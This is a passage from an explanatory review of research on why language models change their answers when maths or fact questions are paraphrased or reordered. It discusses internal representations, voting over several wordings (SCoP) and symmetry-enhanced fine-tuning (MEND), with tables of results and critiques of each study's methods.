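A model could also learn to associate a certain sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb, with a certain kind of answer. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call this a syntactic-domain spurious correlation in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. In their opening example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same sequence.

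To create such a link deliberately, they fine-tuned three OLMo-2 models on 21,606 statements of fact, using a different sentence pattern for each type of fact. Statements linking a person or place to a country might all read "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y", while statements about genre used a different but equally vague pattern. They then tested the models on the facts, worded both in their own pattern and in one from another topic.

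| Change to the sentence | 1 billion weights: own → borrowed | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same pattern | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Borrowing a sentence pattern roughly halved accuracy, although the unmodified sentences were all vague statements of association. Replacing words with antonyms barely reduced accuracy, so the models' answers depended little on what the sentence meant. But the right pattern wasn't enough by itself, because filling it with random words lowered accuracy to between 13% and 24%. The "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is therefore not representative of this experiment.

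The experiment shows that models can learn such links, but the link in its training data was perfect, and ordinary text is much less regular. Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models. On one sentiment task, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69% for "in-domain" prompt templates and 36% for the rest. However, they had defined a template as in-domain if the model answered correctly with it. A template that fails will usually fail again with a synonym swapped in, whatever the reason, so part of the gap comes from sorting templates by whether the model succeeded. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the relevant data, and they tested no reasoning models.

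### Knowledge that some wordings fail to bring up

When a model answers a question correctly in only some wordings, Faghih and colleagues conclude that it has learned the answer but retrieves it inconsistently. The model may instead have learned the answer only partially. If it gives two dates similar probabilities, small changes in wording will change which one it outputs, and it will be right some of the time.

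To separate these, researchers have to look inside the model. One method is *activation patching*, which *PatchLens* (2026) explains with two landmarks. A researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" through a model and saves the internal values (activations) at one point in the network, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the values at that point with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the saved values were enough to cause the shift. If the output doesn't change, the information was somewhere else.

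Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, applied patching to prompts that set the same task in different ways. One prompt might read "The capital city of Japan is", and another give examples ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). They looked at *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and translated their outputs into the nearest words. Some heads produced words that described the task, such as "cities" for capitals, and "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and for examples.

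The heads also affect the answer. When the researchers copied the heads' average activations into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", accuracy rose, and it made little difference whether the activations came from instructions or examples. Activations from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not raise accuracy. Prompts that failed activated the heads more weakly, and strengthening those activations made some of these prompts succeed.

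Some failures came from a competing association. When asked which company makes the Bluesmobile, for example, a model may name the film *The Blues Brothers* instead of Dodge.

This is the best causal evidence for any of the six explanations, though it covers a narrow case. The 17 main tasks were simple, mostly one-word lookups, and the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance on them. The weak prompts failed to evoke the task. Faghih and colleagues suspect a different failure on SimpleQA, where the task is clear but the prompt fails to evoke an obscure fact.

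### Reading order and first steps

Most language models use a *causal mask*, which lets each position draw only on the text before it (Liu and Chu, 2026, *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*). In the reordered version of Priya's problem, the sentence about the bus fare comes before the train price, so the model's representation of that sentence can't include the £7. Later positions can draw on both facts to do the subtraction, so the mask makes the problem more awkward but still solvable.

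The drops in accuracy that Chen and colleagues measured with shuffled rules fit this account. They fit an explanation based on frequency equally well, because textbooks usually give facts in the order the solution uses them. A direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they have the mask, then shuffle the facts for both. No such test on paraphrased or reordered problems seems to exist. The mask also explains little about why changing one word to a synonym can flip an answer, since the order stays the same.

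In early divergence, two opening steps are almost equally likely, so a trivial change of wording can decide between them, and the rest of the reasoning follows from that choice. Models branch this way even when the wording stays the same. In the probe by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B before further training gave an average of 26 different answers in 48 attempts at the same original problem, while the released version gave about two.

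If early branching caused most flips, giving the model a correct first step should prevent them. The closest existing test, the reruns by Hao and colleagues, gives this idea little support, since a model's own correct opening lines made no significant difference. The models may go wrong later in the working, at least on problems as long as those from the Putnam.

### Do paraphrases share an internal meaning?

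Several of these explanations assume that a model represents two paraphrases similarly in some of its layers, and there is decent evidence that it does. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that the internal states for paraphrases are dissimilar in the early layers, where the model is still processing different words, but become similar in the central layers and stay similar almost to the end of the network.

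The model might not use a similarity of this kind when it produces its answer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) distinguishes information that is present in a model's internal states from information that the model uses for its prediction. The multilingual study by Liu and colleagues shows why this distinction matters. In German and other languages with plenty of training text, the internal states for a maths problem stayed close to those for the English version, and they were nearly as close when the model got the answer wrong as when it got it right.

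In one counting experiment, rewording the question changed the model's answer even when the number read from its internal state stayed the same. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B a counting task in five wordings. The right answer was 10. Under both the original wording and a "how many" wording, researchers could read 10 from the model's state at a late layer, but the model answered 14 to the original and 10 to the "how many" version. Under a "tally" wording, the internal reading was 8, yet the model correctly answered 10. The experiment covered only one small model and five wordings, and two states that give the same top number may differ in other ways.

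Liu and Chu give a mathematical account of how internal differences could matter. Let *h* be the model's internal state, Δ*h* the difference between the states for two wordings, and *π*(*y*) the probability of the right answer. To a first approximation,

|Δ log *π*(*y*)| ≤ ‖∇ log *π*(*y*)‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log probability responds to changes in the state. If either factor is close to zero, the answer must have nearly the same probability under both wordings. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gap ‖Δ*h*‖ grew from almost zero to about 70 through the layers. Liu and Chu take this to mean that language models move the states of equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier moves the states of same-class pictures closer together.

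A growing gap between states may reflect longer vectors more than diverging meanings, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that paraphrases grow more alike. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's states to equal length before comparing them, but their formula for language models doesn't include this step. Two states separated by an angle of 10 degrees are 1.7 units apart if each has length 10, and 70 units apart if each has length 400. A large upper bound also doesn't imply a large difference in the answer.

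Liu and Chu ran a causal test. They forced the gap between the states to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity to wording fell. This confirms that the differences between the states carry the effect of the wording. But the result is unsurprising, since a network given nearly the same state should behave more similarly, and it doesn't identify which part of the state represents meaning. The prompts were mostly different templates around the same questions, and the models had at most 4 billion weights.

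Yang and colleagues have shown that a representation shared between prompts helps cause the right answer in simple lookup tasks. For paraphrased reasoning problems, researchers have so far shown only that shared meaning accompanies the right answer. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) lists patching experiments on controlled paraphrases as future work, and *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) still describes the findings on paraphrase robustness as largely behavioural.

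### Do flips prove a lack of understanding?

Some researchers read flips as a sign that models don't process meaning at all. McCoy and colleagues concluded from the multiplication and Celsius experiments that the systems were primarily models of word sequences. Faghih and colleagues write, more cautiously, that conflicting answers call into question whether a model captures the underlying meaning. The argument is that someone who understood Priya's problem would see that the paraphrase is the same problem.

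Wording affects people too. McCoy and colleagues cite a study by Spelke and Tsivkin, which found that bilingual people solved maths problems more effectively in the language they had practised them in. They also cite evidence that readers often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter got the candle. We wouldn't usually conclude from this that these people don't understand arithmetic or English. McCoy and colleagues suspect that alternating capitals would affect people much less than GPT-4, but they didn't test any people.

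The other reply uses a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, what someone knows, and *performance*, what they manage on a given occasion. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) gives an example of how the two can differ in models. It tested whether models could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones when the words were common and when they were very rare. On one construction with "there", rare words lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 76.1% when models had to answer yes or no. When researchers instead used the probabilities the models gave to the sentences, accuracy rose slightly, from 86.0% to 88.6%. The models seem to have kept their grammatical knowledge but had trouble reporting it. On one type of passive sentence, though, rare words lowered accuracy by about 15 points on both measures.

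The claim that a model has an ability despite failing to show it is too easy to make if it excuses every failure. It needs separate evidence of the ability, such as a probability readout that stays accurate or a failed prompt that succeeds when researchers strengthen the right signal. Without that evidence, it is hard to tell whether the model had the ability but didn't show it or was guessing.

Flips are also weaker evidence against understanding than they seem, because many come from chance, bad paraphrases or, as Hua and colleagues argue, rigid grading. A model that changes its answer to a problem it solves half the time is unreliable, but it may still partly understand the problem. The antonym results are stronger evidence, because the fine-tuned OLMo-2 models kept giving the same answer after the sentence's meaning changed. Testing for consistency across paraphrases would not have revealed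 this.

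## Can rewording the question at answer time help?

If a model solves a problem in some wordings but fails it in others, a user can try several wordings and combine the answers, usually by a vote, without changing the model. An earlier method, *self-consistency*, samples many chains of thought for a single wording and takes the most common final answer. Rewording is therefore only worthwhile if it works better than self-consistency with the same amount of compute.

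### Voting over several wordings

Zhou and colleagues introduced a method called SCoP, for Self-Consistency-over-Paraphrases, in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model writes *K* paraphrases of the problem.
2. The same model solves each paraphrase *N*/*K* times, writing out its reasoning.
3. The most common of the *N* answers wins.

They set *N* to 40, so with eight paraphrases, each got five answers, while plain voting used all 40 on the original wording. In the basic version, the prompt contained only a request for a paraphrase. In the guided version, it also included eight example paraphrases, each of which had raised the solve rate of another problem by at least 30 points. Finding such examples requires problems with known answers.

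| Model and test | Plain voting | One paraphrase | Eight paraphrases | Eight, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 76.3% | 72.2% | 79.3% | 80.2% |
| GPT-3.5, AQuA (algebra) | 66.9% | 63.4% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 59.0% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU maths | 52.8% | 48.4% | 55.6% | 56.5% |
| LLaMA-2 70B, GSM8K | 58.7% | 51.0% | 60.3% | 63.3% |
| LLaMA-2 70B, AQuA | 40.5% | 38.1% | 41.4% | 46.5% |
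| LLaMA-2 70B, MATH | 10.5% | 24.6% | 28.1% | 25.2% |
| LLaMA-2 70B, MMLU maths | 32.8% | 27.2% | 35.6% | 37.6% |

Replacing the original question with one paraphrase lowered accuracy in seven of the eight rows, but spreading the answers over eight paraphrases raised it above the original level in all eight. In the remaining row, LLaMA-2 on MATH, a single paraphrase produced most of the gain, so voting across wordings can't be the main reason for it. The gains are small. GPT-3.5 with basic paraphrases gained at most nine problems on any test, and GPT-4, tested on 100 problems from each set, gained between zero and four.

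The improvement looks larger on hard problems, defined as those with an original solve rate of 50% or less. On hard GSM8K problems, guided SCoP raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 24.5% to 40.6%. But this definition selects problems that plain voting did badly on, so almost any second attempt would look better. Plain voting got all the remaining problems right by definition, so SCoP could only match it or do worse. The overall figures imply that SCoP got about 98% of those remaining problems right on GSM8K and 94% on MATH.

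### A vote worked by hand

Given enough answers, plain voting settles on whichever answer is most probable under the original wording. SCoP settles on the answer with the highest *average* probability over the wordings:

average probability of *a* = [*π*₁(*a*) + *π*₂(*a*) + … + *π*ₖ(*a*)] / *K*

where *π*ⱼ(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* under wording *j*. In Priya's problem, a model that misreads "£5 less" as "£5" gets £29 instead of £31, one that forgets a train ticket gets £19, and one that adds £5 instead of subtracting it gets £41. Suppose the user can afford six answers, and counts the original as one of three wordings.

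| Situation | Answers, grouped by wording | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading original, asked six times | 29, 29, 29, 29, 31, 31 | £29 |
| Misleading original, two clear paraphrases | 29, 29 / 31, 31 / 31, 19 | £31 |
| Clear original, two confusing paraphrases | 31, 31 / 31, 29 / 19, 41 | £31 |
| Clear original, two paraphrases with the same fault | 31, 31 / 29, 29 / 29, 29 | £29 |

Asking a question in several wordings helps when the original misleads the model in a way the others don't. Confusing paraphrases do little harm if the wrong answers they produce differ from one another. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the paraphrases that lowered the solve rate did spread the answers out in this way, which would explain why even basic paraphrasing helped.

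The outcome in the last row can happen when a model writes its own misreading into the paraphrases, for instance "the bus costs £5". It then solves the wrong problem correctly every time, and the wrong answer wins the vote. SCoP is exposed to this because the same model writes the paraphrases and solves them. When GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases instead, GPT-3.5's accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems rose from 78% to 84%, but LLaMA-2's accuracy on MMLU maths fell from 37% to 34%.

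Voting can also do harm when the question isn't reworded. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared a single greedy answer with a vote over five sampled answers in two models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The vote changed 4% to 12.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 3% to 10.5% from right to wrong. In 80% to 90% of the cases where it made a right answer wrong, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes.

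### Comparisons at equal cost

Repeatedly sampling answers to the original question is a strong alternative to rewording it. *Sample More, Reflect Less* reports that repeated sampling beat two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work, when all used the same number of tokens. SCoP's budget of 40 answers does not count the calls that write the paraphrases, but eight short rewrites take little compute compared with 40 worked solutions.

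Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, allowed six model calls per problem, including any used for paraphrasing. Averaged over seven maths tests, plain voting beat SCoP by 68.9% to 67.4% with Qwen3-8B and by 68.0% to 66.6% with Qwen3-4B. SCoP was ahead by 0.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and with Qwen3-32B it won all three tests they ran, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. But they ran SCoP with one paraphrase answered five times, the setting that usually lost to plain voting in the original experiments, so the comparison is weak evidence about spreading votes over several wordings.

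One method rewrites a problem only when the model seems uncertain. The model answers twice, and if the answers agree, it stops. If they differ, it answers twice more, and if the new pair agrees, the method takes a vote over all four answers. If the new pair also differs, the model rewrites the problem and answers the new version once. This method scored 75.8% with Qwen3-8B, 6.9 points above plain voting.

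Some of that lead probably comes from shorter text. The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to remove unnecessary description, and the model had a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When Lin and colleagues doubled the limit, the lead over plain voting shrank to 4.2 points for Qwen3-8B and from 5.2 to 2.0 for Qwen3-4B. A useful control would have been to generate one new answer to the original wording after two disagreements. Shortening can also remove information needed to solve a problem. One rewrite kept the question about how likely a football club member is to join the table tennis club but dropped all the membership numbers, so the model made some up.

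Faghih and colleagues also found discouraging results. In 39 of their 52 combinations of model and benchmark, the majority result over all wordings was less accurate than a single answer to the original wording. This understates how well voting could work on maths, because they took the majority of right and wrong marks instead of the most common answer. If the correct answer is £31, and four of nine answers are £31 while the other five are all different, voting would select £31, but their method would mark the question wrong.

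Atta-Duncan ran the most carefully matched comparison, with 9,000 calls on 120 of the short measurement problems. Each method got three calls per problem:

- the original wording three times
- the original and two handwritten paraphrases
- the same quantities in three number formats, such as a decimal, a fraction and a smaller unit

An answer needed two of the three votes. Every answer that won a majority was correct, whether the votes came from the paraphrases or the number formats. The problems were too easy for the five systems, so the test could not rank the two methods.

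### Several wordings in one prompt

A model can also read several wordings together and answer once, without a vote. *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2025) took twelve kinds of paraphrase from research on mathematics teaching.

| Group | Kinds of paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Expression | rewrite the formulas, shorten, change the style, reorder sentences, merge sentences, use a metaphor, change the syntax |
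| Objects | swap the objects, rename the variables, change the setting |
| Structure | break the problem into steps, split a sentence into several |

One of their examples is a problem about how much water will dilute 30 ounces of a 30% acid solution to 20%. The metaphor version replaces the acid with a pot of spicy soup. The version broken into steps isn't a paraphrase in the sense used here, because it leaves out the 20% target and gives a plan for the solution, which is to calculate the amount of acid, set up an equation and solve for *x*.

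GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a small classifier called the selector chose which five kinds to use for each problem. To train the selector, Han and colleagues had a model attempt 6,500 problems in all twelve forms, three times each, and recorded which forms worked best. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Original only | With five random paraphrases | With five selected paraphrases |
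|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.1% | 69.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.3% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.2% | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 66.8% | 68.7% |

The largest gain was 7.7 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, but the selector didn't produce it, since random paraphrases did slightly better. For the other four models, selection beat random choice by one to three points. On the harder AIME problems, the selected paraphrases lowered accuracy for four of the five models, but the differences are small and there are only 30 problems.

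Llama 3.1 8B may have gained so much because it was getting help from a stronger model. Breaking the problem into steps was the most helpful kind of paraphrase for it in several subjects, and raised its accuracy on geometry from 21% to 31%. Its starting score also looks low, given that Faghih and colleagues measured 49.2% for the same model on their own MATH-500 questions. Part of the gain may have come from the extra text leading it to write answers that the grading program could read. Han and colleagues compared these results with a single answer to the original question, not with a vote over six answers to it, so the experiment can't show that paraphrases help more than the same number of repeats.

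### When rewording makes a model guess

Faghih and colleagues tried a version that needs no second model. The model writes several paraphrases of a question and then answers it in the same reply. They tested this on the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
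| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Self-paraphrasing increased correct answers for six of the seven models, and Faghih and colleagues conclude that it helps a model retrieve knowledge it already has. But in five of those six, wrong answers increased much more, because the models attempted more questions. GPT-3.5 gave 3 more correct answers and 29 more wrong ones per 100 questions, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

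A model that guessed more often would produce the same pattern, since a few of the extra guesses would be right. Only GPT-4.1's results fit the retrieval explanation well, with 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o instead answered fewer questions, with 2.5 points fewer correct answers and 6.6 points fewer wrong ones, which many users would consider an improvement. To separate retrieval from guessing, researchers could tell the models to answer every question, with and without paraphrases, and compare the number of correct answers.

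### Cost, and disagreement as a warning

Most questions don't need many answers, so a good deal of the cost is avoidable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Para-Consistency*, took one greedy answer per wording, and report that this needs far fewer answers than sampling does. The method of Lin and colleagues stops early when two answers agree, so its average number of calls is

2 + 2 × (share with a first disagreement) + 2 × (share with a second)

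For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the shares were 33.6% and 23.6%, which gives about 3.1 calls instead of 6. On GSM8K it comes to 2.1.

Stopping early relies on disagreement between answers being a sign of error, and it often is. With the wording of each MATH-500 problem unchanged between answers, Qwen3-8B was right on 94% of the problems where its first two answers agreed, 65% where the first pair differed but the second pair agreed, and 33% where both pairs differed. These figures are approximate, because combining them with the share of problems in each group gives a lower overall accuracy than the paper's main results.

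Disagreement between *different* wordings could also expose errors that one wording causes every time. The idea goes back at least to 2024, when *Just rephrase it!* used rephrased questions to estimate a language model's uncertainty and *Consistency and Uncertainty* did something similar for questions about images. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that reordering the answer options was more helpful for detecting a 0.6-billion-parameter model's errors than comparing the model with a more heavily compressed copy of itself.

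The warning's usefulness depends on how often the model is wrong. In Atta-Duncan's experiment, the three number formats produced some disagreement in 122 of 1,200 cases, but the final answer was right in 121 of them. The paraphrases produced 15 disagreements, all false alarms. Any such test will produce mostly false alarms if the model is rarely wrong, so these counts don't show how the warning would perform on harder questions.

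Agreement between answers is the riskier signal to trust, because a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 graduate students, with 50 answers to each question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. The students wrote their own prompts, so the wording of the instructions varied, but on 28% of the questions every student who tested GPT-4.1 still got a consistent wrong answer.

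## How does symmetry-enhanced training work, and what did it achieve?

Voting over several wordings multiplies the computation needed for every answer. Training a model once to treat all versions of a question alike would take less computation. *Symmetry-enhanced training* attempts this by fine-tuning the model on reordered or padded versions of each problem, all with the same answer. Yao and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 and named it MEND, from "syMmetry-ENhanceD".

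The opening example is a story about popcorn. In four half-minute stretches, 20, 60, 80 and 40 kernels pop. Another 10, a quarter of the last number, pop after the pan comes off the heat, for a total of 210. When the story mentioned the end of cooking too early, DeepSeek-V3 took a quarter of 60 instead of 40 and answered 215. Another version added that five kernels would not have popped without shaking. GPT-4 counted those five twice and also answered 215.

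### Problems as graphs

Yao and colleagues represent a problem as a directed graph, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. Priya's problem has three quantities:

- the train price, £12
- the bus price, which depends on the train price
- the total, which depends on both prices

A quantity with a stated value, such as the train price, is a *leaf*. The quantity the question asks for, here the total, is the *root*. A correct solution must reach each quantity after the ones it depends on, so the order here must be train, bus, total. Larger problems often allow several valid orders.

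The underlying meaning of a question is its graph and the values of the graph's leaves. Yao and colleagues call two questions symmetric if the map *f* sends both to the same meaning.

An irrelevant fact such as "A ferry ticket costs £9" adds a quantity with no arrow leading to the total. The padded question therefore counts as symmetric to the original only if *f* discards every quantity that doesn't lead to the root. Yao and colleagues don't state this step, but their method depends on it.

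### Extracting facts and reasoning from them

Yao and colleagues divide answering into two stages. The model extracts some information *z* from the question *q*, then works towards the right answer *y*. In simplified form,

P(*y* | *q*) = Σ P(*z* | *q*) × P(*y* | *z*, *q*), summing over every possible *z*

Suppose a model extracts the facts correctly 95% of the time when they appear in solution order and 50% of the time when they appear in reverse. If it then reasons correctly 90% of the time, its accuracy is about 86% in solution order and 45% in reverse, ignoring lucky guesses. MEND is meant to improve extraction, while earlier work on training data mostly tried to improve the worked solutions.

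The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds for any model, so it doesn't show that extraction is the weak point. Its second factor also contains *q*, which means wording could affect the reasoning even if extraction were perfect. Evidence for MEND therefore has to come from experiments.

### The algorithm on a four-sentence problem

MEND produces new training examples mechanically, without a person or a language model rewriting anything. With two irrelevant facts per version, it would treat Priya's problem like this:

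1. **Split** the question into its four sentences: the train price, the bus price, the purchase and the question itself.
2. **Shuffle** the facts, for example into the order purchase, bus price, train price.
3. **Add unconnected facts**, such as "A ferry ticket costs £9" and "A tram ticket costs £2 more than a ferry ticket".
4. **Shuffle again.** The result might be: "A tram ticket costs £2 more than a ferry ticket. Priya buys two train tickets and one bus ticket. A train ticket costs £12. A ferry ticket costs £9. A bus ticket costs £5 less than a train ticket. How much does she pay?"
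5. **Keep the answer.** The new question gets the old worked solution: the train costs £12, the bus costs 12 − 5 = 7, and the total is 12 + 12 + 7 = 31.

Repeating this *K* times gives *K* new examples alongside the original. (The first shuffle is unnecessary, since the second mixes everything anyway. Read literally, the published algorithm also shuffles the final question in among the facts, but the examples in the paper put it last.)

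All versions share one worked solution, which restates the necessary facts in the order it uses them and omits the rest. Fine-tuning on these examples therefore trains the model to sort and filter the facts as it writes.

### Reordered facts

The main tests used PromptBench, a program that generates arithmetic problems from random graphs. Quantities have meaningless names, and each fact follows a template, as in "The value of aag is 8". The operations are addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on problems of difficulty levels 2 and 3, then tested it on levels 1 to 4, using 200 problems for each combination of level and order. The table gives average accuracy over the four levels, with accuracy at level 4 in brackets.

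| Method | Solution order | Random order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.6% (32.0%) | 43.8% (0.0%) | 37.8% (1.0%) |
| Fine-tuning on varied solutions | 79.6% (33.0%) | 44.1% (1.0%) | 32.9% (0.5%) |
| SCoP with eight versions | 64.6% (9.0%) | 62.6% (12.5%) | 62.6% (8.0%) |
| MEND | 80.8% (37.5%) | 80.0% (37.5%) | 80.8% (41.0%) |

Ordinary fine-tuning used questions in solution order only, and the resulting model did badly on any other order. At level 3 with random order, this model scored 10.5% and MEND scored 85.5%. MEND's lead in solution order was much smaller, at 3.2 points, and could be due to chance.

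MEND nearly eliminated the effect of order on average accuracy, but accuracy still fell on harder problems. It dropped from about 87% at level 3 to about 39% at level 4, which is harder than anything in the training data, and the drop was similar in all three orders. Many of the remaining errors may be arithmetic mistakes, since repeated multiplication and squaring quickly produce large numbers.

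The comparison with SCoP, which votes over several wordings of a question, is weak evidence about paraphrasing. The fine-tuned models had lost some of their ability to paraphrase, so Yao and colleagues shuffled the sentences instead. Shuffling changed questions from solution order into orders the model had never trained on, which explains why voting lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 64.6%.

MEND also made the accuracy of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B more even across the three orders. The model averaged 73.1%, 72.0% and 71.4% with MEND, compared with 74.1%, 42.4% and 26.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. But on level 4 problems in solution order, MEND halved the model's accuracy, from 23.0% to 11.5%. That is 23 fewer right answers out of 200, which is probably too many to be due to chance.

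Research on three-dimensional shapes suggests a possible reason. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a proof that randomising a feature in the training data can hurt performance when that feature correlates with useful information. The order of the facts is a clue to the order of the steps, and a very small model may depend on it.

### Up to 40 irrelevant facts

In another set of tests, the training questions contained up to four irrelevant facts and the test questions up to 40. The ordinary model's accuracy fell steeply as the number of irrelevant facts grew, while MEND's stayed nearly level. MEND did best in most of these comparisons, although SCoP did well on easier true-or-false logic problems with the 3-billion-parameter model.

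Yao and colleagues report how much accuracy varied on the arithmetic problems. Expressed as standard deviations in percentage points, their figures are:

| Method | Between orders | Between numbers of irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 14.0 | 31.1 |
| Fine-tuning on varied solutions | 26.9 | 38.7 |
| SCoP with eight versions | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| MEND | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Yao and colleagues call this measure the variance of variations, after Zhou and colleagues, but they apply it to the accuracy of whole test sets, not individual questions, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. If each order used the same problems, MEND's accuracy in the reordering tests would be consistent with a strict accuracy anywhere from about 63% to 80%. Yao and colleagues don't report strict accuracy, so it's unclear how often MEND's answers to individual questions still depended on the order.

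For the 1-billion-parameter model on the logic problems, the reported agreement between repeated answers and the majority answer averaged 98% to 99% with MEND and 74% to 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. The answer to each problem is 0 or 1, so if every reply gives one of the two, agreement can't fall below 50%.

Instead of padding the training questions, *DAGGER* (2026) trains a model to write each problem as a graph, with separate nodes for distracting quantities. In effect, the model has to compute *f* explicitly. The training problems contained no added distractors, to test whether the graph format alone could teach a model to cope with them.

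### Varying the questions or the solutions

Many problems can be solved in more than one order. If Priya also bought a ferry ticket, a solver could work out either the bus fare or the ferry fare first. Fine-tuning on varied solutions trains the model on these different orders while leaving the question unchanged. In the tests above, it helped slightly with questions in solution order and hardly at all with the others.

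Yao and colleagues also compared the two approaches on the 1-billion-parameter model, using one to five times the original amount of training data. Adding more solutions quickly raised accuracy on unpadded questions in solution order, but helped much less with shuffled or padded ones. MEND did better on those at every amount of training data, which they describe as greater data efficiency.

This comparison favours MEND, because shuffled and padded questions resembled its training data but were new to the other model. A fairer control would be a model trained on the same number of *different* problems, each shuffled and padded once. That would show whether training on several versions of one problem helps, or whether any shuffled and padded problems would work as well.

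The closest thing to this control is Yao and colleagues' MEND-RC variant, which shuffles and pads each training question but adds extra solutions instead of further versions of the question. Its standard deviation was 6.3 points between orders and 1.8 between numbers of irrelevant facts, compared with 14.0 and 31.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. It was less accurate than full MEND, but much of the steadiness seems to come from training on shuffled and padded questions. Pairing several versions of the same problem may matter less than the name "symmetry-enhanced" implies.

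### The attention probe

To test whether MEND really improves extraction, Yao and colleagues looked at the model's *attention weights*, which control how much each position draws on earlier ones. They took the weights linking the question to each fact, averaged them over attention heads, and trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to predict from them whether the fact was needed:

P(fact is needed) = σ(*w*·*A* + *b*)

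Here *A* is the averaged weights, *w* and *b* are numbers the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. On logic problems, the probe separated needed from irrelevant facts much better in the MEND-trained 1-billion-parameter model than in models with ordinary or varied-solution training.

This is only weak evidence of better extraction. Yao and colleagues did not alter the weights to see whether the answers changed, so the model may not use this information. The probe also tests only whether facts are relevant, so it can't explain why MEND handles reordering. An earlier kind of probe, based on nearest neighbours, found only minor differences between the training methods on heavily padded problems. Yao and colleagues give a sensible technical reason for replacing it, but the strength of the result depends on which probe is used.

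The results for MEND-RC raise another doubt. Probing showed no significant improvement over ordinary training for this variant, yet MEND-RC's accuracy was almost as steady as MEND's when irrelevant facts were added. The two results come from different tasks and model sizes, so they don't strictly conflict.

A model can evidently represent two orders of the same facts differently and still answer both correctly, so consistent answers don't show that it ignores order internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters problems such as finding G(F(3)) from a list that includes F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2. Each problem appeared in 50 orders. More accurate models tended to have more distinct internal states for different orders, with rank correlations of 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 in three settings.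 The lowest correlation became inconclusive after Tao controlled for model size, and the results don't show that tracking order improves reasoning.

### How far the tests go beyond the training data

MEND's most impressive result is that a model trained on problems with at most four irrelevant facts could handle problems with 40. But the irrelevant facts are easy to recognise. They share no names with the relevant ones, so a solver can find everything it needs by tracing names back from the question. The kiwi problem has only one irrelevant clause, but the solver has to judge whether being "a bit smaller than average" affects the count. MEND's success with unconnected facts doesn't show that it would help a model make that judgement.

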